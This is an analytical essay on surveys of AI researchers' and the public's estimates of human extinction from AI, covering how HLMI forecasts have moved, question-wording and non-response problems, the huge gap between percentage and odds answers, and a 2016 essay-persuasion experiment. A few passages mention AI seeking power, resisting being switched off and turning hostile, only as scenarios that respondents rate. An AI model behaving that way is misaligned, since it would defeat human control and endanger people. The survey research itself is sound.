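The 10% seems to result from the same conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in its own polls, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could wipe us out.

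The researchers' error is smaller than the medians suggest. On the general question, 47% of them gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 51% on the question about control. A 4-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more.

The means differed more. On the general question the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. For the "extremely bad" effect of HLMI it was only 9%. If anything, this second mean should be higher, because people answering that question are told to assume that HLMI arrives, and a catastrophe from AI should be more likely if it does. The difference probably comes from the format, since people answering a single question about extinction don't have to weigh it against the good outcomes.

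Researchers can expect AI to turn out well and still see a substantial chance of disaster. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

The survey also covered two steps toward a hostile superintelligence. Respondents gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Other respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which is central to Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower us. These figures cover different periods and come from different subsets of respondents, so we can't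 multiply them to get a probability of catastrophe, but they suggest that researchers are more doubtful that AI will seek power than that it will far surpass human abilities.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so the four surveys can show whether opinion has changed.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
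| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts of the 2022 survey give Grace and colleagues' original figure of 2059, which they revised after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be sampling error. Inviting researchers from four more venues doesn't explain it either, because those who had published at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else. The obvious possible cause is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. Even in the question format that produced later dates, the 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

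Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers predicted earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to change. The mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though they expected HLMI 13 years earlier.

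AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same extinction figures, rounded.

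The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the rest of the data show a much smaller change. The mean rose by about 2 points. Across the three extinction questions, the share of researchers giving at least 10% rose from roughly 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was just enough to move the median to 10%.

The December 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews ran a much smaller poll of 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined artificial general intelligence as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is far easier to achieve than HLMI, so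 the poll doesn't show that researchers now expect HLMI much earlier than 2042.

### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the survey's questions presuppose an existential-risk view of AI. His objection is fair for some of the questions. The one on long-run effects requires respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and gives human extinction as its example of a very bad outcome. Another set opens with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

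AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that critics have misunderstood the survey's contents. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. The questionnaire does cover a wide range of risks. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information drew substantial or extreme concern from the largest share of respondents, 86%.

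The assumption about HLMI probably matters less than Dietterich feared. The general extinction question omits it, yet the median answer was also 5% and the mean was higher.

A subtler form of the objection is harder to answer. People who are asked for the probability of human extinction can infer that somebody considers it a serious possibility, and may then feel reckless typing 0. An open question avoids this, and Portfolio mentions one put to more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. However, a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may well be more concerned about deepfakes, which already exist. The two results are compatible, because the open question measures what concerns researchers most, while the AI Impacts survey measures how likely they say extinction is when asked about it.

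### The people who didn't reply

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so the other 85% could in principle hold quite different views. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts had posted its results, suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI hadn't opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys like this may instead attract people who are optimistic about how far the field can go. That bias would make the forecast dates too early but wouldn't necessarily affect the risk estimates.

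AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal for a mailing of this size. It also argues that few people quit over the questions on extinction, since 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey. It adds that even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried, the median estimates would still be at least 5%.

The most persuasive evidence that activists didn't skew the results comes from respondents with no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impact of machines smarter than humans, and only 10% said "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

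The survey may still have the opposite problem if sceptics stayed away because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people who declined because of their opinions might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks this is too high. Suppose the figure is right, that all of these people would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. On the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Adding the sceptics would lower that to 53%, so the median would still be 5%. To push the median lower, about one in six non-respondents would have to be such sceptics, which is a lot but not impossible.

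Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the predicted dates slightly earlier and the risk estimates slightly higher.

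The shortage of industry researchers may be more serious, because they include the people building the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest survey underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than people at the top companies about explosive growth in AI abilities. This suggests that the 50% date would be earlier if more company researchers took part, but 25 interviews aren't enough to estimate by how much.

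### Why researchers disagree

Individual researchers disagree widely, which averages don't show. When Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that AI could automate everything by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, what they thought of common objections, and how they reacted to the field's arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. A machine that resists being switched off sounds like science fiction to someone with the first view but is an obvious worry to someone with the second.

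Many of the experts didn't know the arguments they were rejecting. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Field infers that researchers who want to convince their colleagues should start by explaining the basics.

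That would work only if ignorance causes the lack of concern, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find the idea far-fetched have little reason to read about it. In the AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Separating the two explanations requires giving the arguments to people who haven't chosen to read them and seeing whether their estimates change.

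## Lay estimates of human extinction in percentages and in odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate short-range forecasts), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. It asked them for the chance, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median total risk of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, so the graduates' median fell between the two. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he first wondered whether the tournament had taught the institute anything it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

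The institute then surveyed the same people again, this time asking for odds. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

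The ratio between the two medians for extinction from any cause is

0.05 ÷ (1/15,000,000) = 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000.

For extinction caused by AI, the lay estimate in percentages is 600,000 times the estimate in odds. By comparison, the experts' median for total extinction risk was only six times the superforecasters'. With 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths (the number of people multiplied by the probability), and a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530.

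Few respondents can have been very confident in either estimate. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 implies that humanity will last about another 1,500 years on average, while a 1 in 15 million chance implies more than a billion years. Someone who had thought the matter through wouldn't switch between these estimates because the answer format changed.

The relative size of the risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that surveys may be better at showing how people rank dangers by size than how large they think each one is.

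### Odds or examples?

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It also asked the same people twice, so a respondent who had answered 5% and then saw a list that included lightning deaths and future presidents might have guessed that the researchers considered her first answer too high.

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the switch to odds or the examples of rare events mattered more. One thought that odds would lower the answers even with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%. Another expected the rare examples to matter more and proposed an experiment with two groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events, with lightning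 given as 0.0003% and the presidency as 0.00001%. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6), finding two people with the same birthday among ten (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

These two groups would fill the gaps in the institute's design:

| | Answers in percentages | Answers in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Common examples or none | Median of 5% | Proposed |
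| Rare examples | Proposed | Median of 1 in 15 million |

If the examples caused the drop, people who saw rare events would give tiny answers even in percentages, and people who saw common events would give much larger ones even in odds. If the odds format caused it, answers would be tiny in odds and much larger in percentages, whichever examples people saw. A test to separate these explanations would randomly assign new people to the four combinations of examples and format, because the institute's existing results come from one sample at two different times.

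The institute has run part of such a test. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it gave members of the public a new list without the rarest events, and that several of them chose the lowest number on whichever list they saw. For these people, at least, the examples acted as anchors. Karger wasn't sure whether they were very bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they would be using the list as a rating scale and choosing its lowest step, regardless of the number attached to it.

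There is also reason to expect odds alone to have some effect. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived a risk as 30 percentage points higher when it was written as "1 in x" than when it was written as a percentage. This fits what Schneider and colleagues reported about frequencies, and it could affect both the answers people give and how they read other people's. If 1 in 100 feels more alarming than 1%, a person who is only slightly worried will choose longer odds to express the same feeling. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that people judging the chance of an avalanche sometimes gave lower estimates as frequencies than as percentages.

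These effects are tiny compared with a factor of 750,000, but neither study dealt with very small chances. The lowest risk in the COVID-19 comparison was 0.1%, where the difference between formats may already have been shrinking. In the avalanche study, the median estimates for the five danger levels ran from 5% to 90%. For much rarer events, odds are also easier to write, since 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%. The examples clearly matter, but it is impossible to tell from these results whether odds without examples would have cut the median by a factor of 10 or 10,000.

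The percentage answers don't necessarily reflect people's beliefs better than the odds do, because percentages can pull answers upwards. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said no, maybe 15%. She may have meant something like "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", which Karger's respondents might have expressed as 1 in 30 million after seeing the list.

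Percentage surveys also disagree with one another. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 and got a median of about 15%, although the most common answer was only about 1%. That median is more than seven times the institute's 2% for AI and three times its median for all causes combined. The institute surveyed only college graduates, which may explain part of the difference.

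### Would experts' answers fall too?

Experts and superforecasters gave their estimates without doing the odds exercise. One of the institute's researchers, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected them less than it affected the public. Most of the experts already had views on these risks, so the question had less room to influence their answers. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and should be less likely to treat 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 as different amounts.

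The reader who had blamed the odds format agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. The public's median fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the experts' estimates fell by four and the superforecasters' by three, the researcher would be right that both groups were less affected. But the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000, and the superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000. The risk would look negligible to many people, and the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

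Those numbers are only an illustration, but no measurement ruled them out. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the exercise on experts or superforecasters, though it might. He added that the result should make people wary of taking the tournament's percentages at face value, since the public had given roughly the same percentages before seeing the examples.

Experts may also have had anchors of their own. The institute's background material on AI risk for the tournament listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The median AI expert's final estimate was 3%. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in a million would have needed some confidence to depart from every number on the list. This doesn't prove that the list influenced anyone, because experts who knew the field had probably seen such figures before.

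### Practising on events with known probabilities

Because researchers can't check estimates of human extinction against the outcome, they can instead ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and see which way of asking produces the most accurate answers. The institute has been running a large experiment like this, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. In 2024 Karger said that some methods seemed to give better forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he didn't know whether the result would hold up.

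Karger demonstrated the idea on Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him. Asked for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison moved her estimate from at least 20 times too low to only slightly too low.

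It also raised her estimate, so examples can give people useful information as well as an arbitrary number to copy. But Rodriguez could reason from lightning to stings because she had some idea of how the two compare. How often lightning kills people is almost no guide to how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Karger thinks most people have little sense of the difference between 1% and 1 in a million, and that a good range of examples would help them. If he is right, the method that works best for stings should at least prevent some careless answers about extinction, though nobody could confirm that it makes those answers accurate.

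Another way to help people with small numbers, suggested to the institute by a reader, is to have respondents first choose between broad bands, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow their answer down. This would make very small chances as easy to select as large ones, although the bands could also become anchors. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would learn that she had assigned 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise her answers if that seemed wrong.

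The same reader thought that errors at the bottom of the scale would mostly be overestimates. People so rarely think about chances of 1 in 100 million that those who believe in one are likely to write 1 in 100,000, which already feels extremely rare. If so, percentage surveys would tend to overstate the estimates of people who consider extinction extremely unlikely. The follow-up survey doesn't test this directly, because its examples could have pushed people's answers too low.

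### From 5% in America to 15% in China

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also found a median of 5% among Americans, both in a July 2022 survey of 185 people and in a March 2024 survey of another 251. The surveys asked about extinction from any cause and took answers from 0% to 100%. In February 2023, 143 people in China answered a similar question, and their median was 15%.

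Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, partly because earlier research suggested that people in collectivist societies are more optimistic about the future. The question should have lowered the Chinese answers too, since it covered "this century" while the American one covered the next 100 years. Even so, the difference between the countries wasn't statistically significant, and it almost disappears in the means:

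| Sample | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 185 | 5% | 20.1% |
| China, 2023 | 143 | 15% | 22.5% |
| United States, 2024 | 251 | 5% | 15.4% |

The Chinese respondents' median estimate of the risk was three times the Americans', but their mean was only slightly higher than the American mean in 2022. In all three samples, a minority with very high estimates raised the mean, and roughly a quarter of people put the chance below 1%.

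The American samples agree on 5% with each other and with the Forecasting Research Institute's 912 graduates. This agreement could equally come from a shared habit of typing 5% to mean "small", so it does not show that the figure is trustworthy.

Americans do not always give that figure when they answer in percentages. In an experiment that Coleman and colleagues ran in March 2023, the control group gave a median of 12%. Their question named nuclear war, an asteroid, AI and engineered pandemics as possible causes, whereas the 2024 question named none. Naming causes may have raised the estimate by making extinction easier to imagine. YouGov similarly found more concern about some specific causes than about extinction in general. Coleman and colleagues recommend that future researchers compare general and specific wordings.

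### How likely is likely enough?

The median American in these surveys sees a 1 in 20 chance of human extinction within a century. However, when Coleman and colleagues asked their 2024 sample to rank eight problems by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Similarly, some voters told *The Argument* that AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name it as a leading issue.

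Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely human extinction this century would have to be before governments and society should put preventing it above everything else, a figure they call the required likelihood. The median was 30% in the 2022 American sample and 40% in the Chinese one. Among the Americans, 71.4% gave a required likelihood higher than their own estimate of the chance of extinction, which, taken literally, means they didn't think extinction was likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority.

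Their other answers make that reading doubtful. In the same American sample, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, while 71.4% gave numbers implying that it shouldn't. These shares add up to 134.1%, so at least 34% of the respondents must have done both. Either they agreed too readily with a worthy-sounding statement, or their numbers don't reflect what they think.

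In January 2023 Coleman and colleagues tried to lower how likely people said human extinction would have to be before it became the top priority, and to see whether their priorities changed as a result. They randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to two groups. One group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The researchers hoped that people who had just thought about a city would notice how much more was at stake in extinction.

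Considering the city seemed to lower the likelihood people required. The median was 20% in the control group and 9.5% in the group that had considered the city. But 9.5% is still far higher than simple arithmetic would suggest. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who required a 20% chance for the city would need only a 0.0025% chance (1 in 40,000) for the world to reach the same number of expected deaths.

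Participants then rated whether to prioritise reducing extinction risk or each of five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risk). The control group averaged 0.54 and the other group 0.64, a difference that chance could easily produce. Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people don't set priorities by comparing how likely they think extinction is with how likely it would have to be to take priority.

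That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The city question reduced the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%, a change of only about one participant in eight. If each of those participants had moved a full point towards extinction risk, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10, and with about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 0.2. The result is consistent with both no effect and roughly the effect we'd expect if the probabilities did guide people's priorities.

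The city question may have lowered the estimate to 9.5% without changing what respondents believed. Someone who has just written 20% for a city knows that her number for the whole world should be lower, and she can write a lower one without caring any more about extinction than before. In that case, she would have no reason to change her priorities.

### Teaching people to multiply

In March 2023 Coleman and colleagues ran another experiment, with 568 Americans, to see whether people neglect small risks of huge disasters because nobody has taught them to weigh probability against size. Half the participants took a 10- to 15-minute course in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people has a higher expected value than saving one person for certain, because it saves 100 people on average. The course used cases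 such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that would kill thousands without safety preparations, and 85.4% of the trained participants solved at least two of its three practice problems. The researchers then told this group to apply the method to questions about extinction.

The course had almost no effect on the answers it was meant to change. The median required likelihood was 22% without training and 20% with it, and average priorities were −0.68 and −0.69. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century fell from 12% to 5%, so the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate rose from 60.9% to 77%, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

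A course that contained no information about the risk of extinction more than halved people's estimates of it. The course may have encouraged them to think more carefully about probabilities, or its examples of unlikely disasters may have worked as anchors, as the Forecasting Research Institute's lightning strikes and presidents seem to have done. The control group had no alternative task, so the experiment can't show whether the content mattered or whether any 15 minutes of practice with numbers would have had the same effect.

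Coleman and colleagues suggest several reasons why priorities stayed the same. Participants may not have known how to apply the course to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or their priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever numbers they give. A comparison between the two experiments casts some doubt on the last explanation. The control group averaged +0.54 in January and −0.68 in March on what was nominally the same scale, a gap about twelve times the effect of the city question. The cause is unclear because the samples were separate and the surveys put their questions in a different order, but answers about priorities evidently depend on something other than settled conviction.

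People could sincerely give extinction a 5% chance and still have good reasons for ranking it low. They may feel a stronger duty to those who are suffering now than to people who don't yet exist, a possibility Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine rigorously. They may also doubt that more money would help. In the 2022 American sample, 92.4% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone can believe that and still expect much better results from spending on hospitals.

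Karger also asked about the odds survey whether the way researchers ask for the probability affects people's views on what should be done at all. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or in odds with examples of rare events, then asking everyone the same questions about priorities. If one group said 5% and the other 1 in 15 million, but both wanted equally strong action, that would suggest that the probabilities people state have little to do with what they want done. It would be much better evidence for this than the city question or the training course.

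## The 2016 Slate Star Codex essay experiment

In September 2016 Scott Alexander invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to take part in the *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016). He had been drafting an essay on AI risk and wanted to check whether somebody else's was already better before he promoted his own. He also wanted to know whether online essays change people's minds about complicated subjects at all. More than 3,000 people took part. Alexander used a rule to assign what each of them read, so differences between the groups can't come from worried people seeking out worrying essays.

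### Four essays and a control text

Alexander assigned each reader a text by the last digit of their birth date. Readers with a 0 or 1 got *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, by Tim Urban of the blog Wait But Why. Those with a 2 or 3 got a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*, those with a 4 or 5 got Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, and those with a 6 or 7 got Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Everyone else got a control text unrelated to AI risk, *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* by the physicist Sean Carroll.

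Alexander copied all five essays to his own site and removed the authors' names so that readers' opinions of the writers wouldn't affect their judgments. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 67% of readers had no idea who had written their essay, and only about 10% were fairly sure. Alexander had told people they could stop reading whenever they liked, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive. 70% said they had finished, and another 22% said they had read at least half. Some were probably exaggerating, since Alexander noticed that a lot of people claimed to have read a 20,000-word essay in ten minutes.

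The Slate Star Codex invitation also assigned readers to one of two forms by surname, A to M or N to Z. Both forms included questions about AI after the essay, but only one also included them before it. The "before" averages therefore come from about half of the sample, while the "after" averages combine both halves. Alexander reports that the two halves changed in the same way, but one half gave no earlier ratings, so he can only have compared the final scores.

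### The wording of the questions

Participants gave all their answers on scales from 1 to 10. A commenter noted that the form labelled the ends "Very unlikely" and "Very likely" but did not define the numbers in between. Before collecting any data, Alexander chose the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" as his main outcome.

Scott Alexander's summary of the results shortens the question on hostility. On the form, as participants quoted it in the comments, they had to estimate how likely a superintelligent AI was to "become hostile to humanity or in conflict with human interests", assuming "no particular efforts to avert this".

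Because the wording includes conflicts of interest, the question covers much more than hatred of humans. It also excludes anything safety researchers might do to prevent the conflict, so someone who expects them to succeed could answer 10 and not be worried at all. One reader found four people in the published data who gave a 10 to human-level AI this century, to hostility and to humanity's defeat, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another reader suggested that the exclusion of safety work might explain these answers.

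At least one other question combined two claims. It stated that AI risk is an important issue "and we need to study strategies to minimize it". One participant said he would have rated the importance of AI risk a 6 or 7, but he rated the whole statement a 3 because he thought it was too early to plan any strategy.

### What changed after reading

Overall concern rose by an average of half a point. Alexander also gives the averages for five more specific questions:

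| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Every nonzero change was statistically significant. Alexander concluded that readers most doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would become superintelligent within a year. He found this encouraging because AI could be dangerous even if neither was true.

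The low rating for the one-year question is hard to interpret. One commenter gave it a low number even though he thinks AI will probably improve itself very rapidly at some point. He thinks a machine might first have to get well beyond human level, which might take more than a year.

The four essays on AI risk had about the same effect, and the differences among them weren't statistically significant. The gap between the essays and the control text was significant but less than a full point, since all five groups had average concern between 5 and 6 after reading. Several commenters thought Urban's essay was easily the worst, partly because of its graphs, but it was about as persuasive as the others. Cantor said his own essay was only slightly less persuasive than the others and about a fifth as long.

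The essays concentrated on different steps of the argument, so Alexander was a little surprised that none stood out on any particular question. He wondered whether people who became more worried in general had raised all their answers. That would explain the similar results, but it doesn't fit the 30-year question, where the average stayed at 7.3.

One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that reading any long text about AI risk makes the subject feel more important, whatever its arguments. Carroll's essay can't rule this out because it isn't about AI risk. A better test would have been a text that discusses the danger at length without arguing that it is real.

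Alexander expected newcomers to change their minds more than people who knew the debate, and reported that they hadn't. About 1,000 participants, or 38%, had only "a little familiarity" with AI risk. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which he considered not very different from the overall 0.5, given the smaller sample. But the overall figure includes these participants, so concern among the other 62% rose by only about 0.3 points. Chance may account for some of the gap, but the essays seem to have raised concern more among people who knew less.

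That would make sense, since an argument you have already considered shouldn't change your mind much the second time. People who knew little about AI also tended to start with less concern, so their concern had more room to rise.

### Multiplying the steps

Alexander's questions follow the chain from human-level AI to humanity's defeat, so it is tempting to multiply the answers as the chain rule does with probabilities. Reading each average as tenths, so that 5.7 becomes 57%, and using the 30-year step gives

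before: 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.181, or about 18%

after: 0.59 × 0.73 × 0.68 × 0.71 = 0.208, or about 21%.

However, on a scale that starts at 1, this reading doesn't allow anyone to answer less than 10%. We could instead let 1 stand for 0% and 10 for 100% by subtracting 1 from each average and dividing by 9. The 5.7 then becomes 4.7 ÷ 9, or 52%, and the products are

before: 0.522 × 0.700 × 0.600 × 0.644 = 0.141, or about 14%

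after: 0.544 × 0.700 × 0.644 × 0.678 = 0.166, or about 17%.

One participant read the ratings a third way, as ten equal bands of probability, with 1 meaning 0 to 10%, though he didn't expect everyone else to do the same. Using the middle of each band gives about 13% before and 15% after.

Under any of these conversions, the essays raised the product by 2 or 3 percentage points. Switching from tenths to either of the other conversions lowers it by 4 to 6 points, so the choice of conversion changes the product more than the essays did.

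Ratings aren't probabilities, so none of these figures is the sample's estimate of the risk. The ends of the scale are especially uncertain. The commenter who described the labels asked whether a 1 meant 14%, 1%, 0.01% or zero, and found that 15 to 20% of people had chosen 1 or 10 on the questions he checked. Another participant didn't know what a concern of 3 meant, and admitted generally liking the numbers 3 and 7.

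Multiplying the averages would give the wrong answer even if the ratings were true probabilities. Suppose one person puts each of the four steps at 90% and another puts each at 30%. Their estimates for the whole chain are 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which average 33%. But the average for each step is 60%, and 0.6⁴ is only 13%. The product of averages is too low because the same person gives the higher estimate at every step. People who are worried about AI probably tend to give high answers throughout, and if so, the same error affects Alexander's data. He published the individual answers, so anyone could multiply each person's ratings before averaging, but the result would still be a product of ratings rather than probabilities.

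The event at the end of this chain is also oddly defined. Human-level AI has to arrive before 2100, but superintelligence could follow as late as 2130. Respondents then estimate the chance of hostility assuming that nobody makes a particular effort to prevent a conflict. A respondent who thinks such efforts will probably succeed would give a much lower figure without that assumption.

### One month later

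In *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander (2016) asked the same people to answer a brief set of questions again four weeks after the original invitation, this time with nothing to read. A participant's comment shows that the question on hostility had the same wording as before, including the condition about efforts to avert a conflict.

After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Overall concern rose by about 0.5 points on the first day, then fell by about 0.2. The readers of the AI essays were still more concerned than the control group, which is good evidence that the essays did more than create a passing mood.

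The two-thirds figure excludes Cantor's essay, whose readers lost much more of their initial rise than the other groups. Alexander attributed this difference to noise, but also reported that all four essay groups were still significantly above the control group. A commenter pointed out that after a month, Cantor's readers were further from the other essay groups than from the control group. If the larger gap was noise, it is hard to see why the smaller one should count as a real effect.

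A reader counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the follow-up, so 35% of respondents had dropped out. He suspected that those people found the subject unpleasant and thought their absence might have produced the whole effect. Alexander replied that concern had risen within the first survey, on a single day, and had fallen slightly by the second.

This is a good answer for the initial rise, but dropout could still distort the estimate of how much of it lasted. Suppose the people who left had at first changed their estimates as much as those who stayed. If they lost the whole effect within a month, only 43% of it remained across the full sample (the 65% who stayed kept two-thirds of it). If they kept all of it, 78% remained. Some people left for reasons unrelated to AI, including one who said he didn't read the blog regularly and had missed the follow-up.

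A form error could also have affected the control group. At first the follow-up form had no option for people whose birth dates ended in 8, who made up about half of that group. Alexander corrected the form after the first commenter pointed this out, but some of these people may already have given up or picked another digit.

Participants also kept reading about AI between the first survey and the follow-up. One bought *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, after taking the first survey and found the book overwrought and unconvincing. If an essay leads people to other material, the follow-up measures the effect of everything they read that month.

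### Persuasion or politeness?

One reader suspected that people had raised their ratings out of politeness. Another participant gave this some support, admitting to feeling obliged to show at least some increase after the essay to avoid seeming closed to argument.

Alexander replied that people were less aware of their group than his critic assumed, because readers kept commenting that they couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI. Comments from the control group suggest both were partly right. One person never thought of a control group, although the instructions mentioned it. Another recognised Carroll's essay as the control text and more or less repeated the earlier answers.

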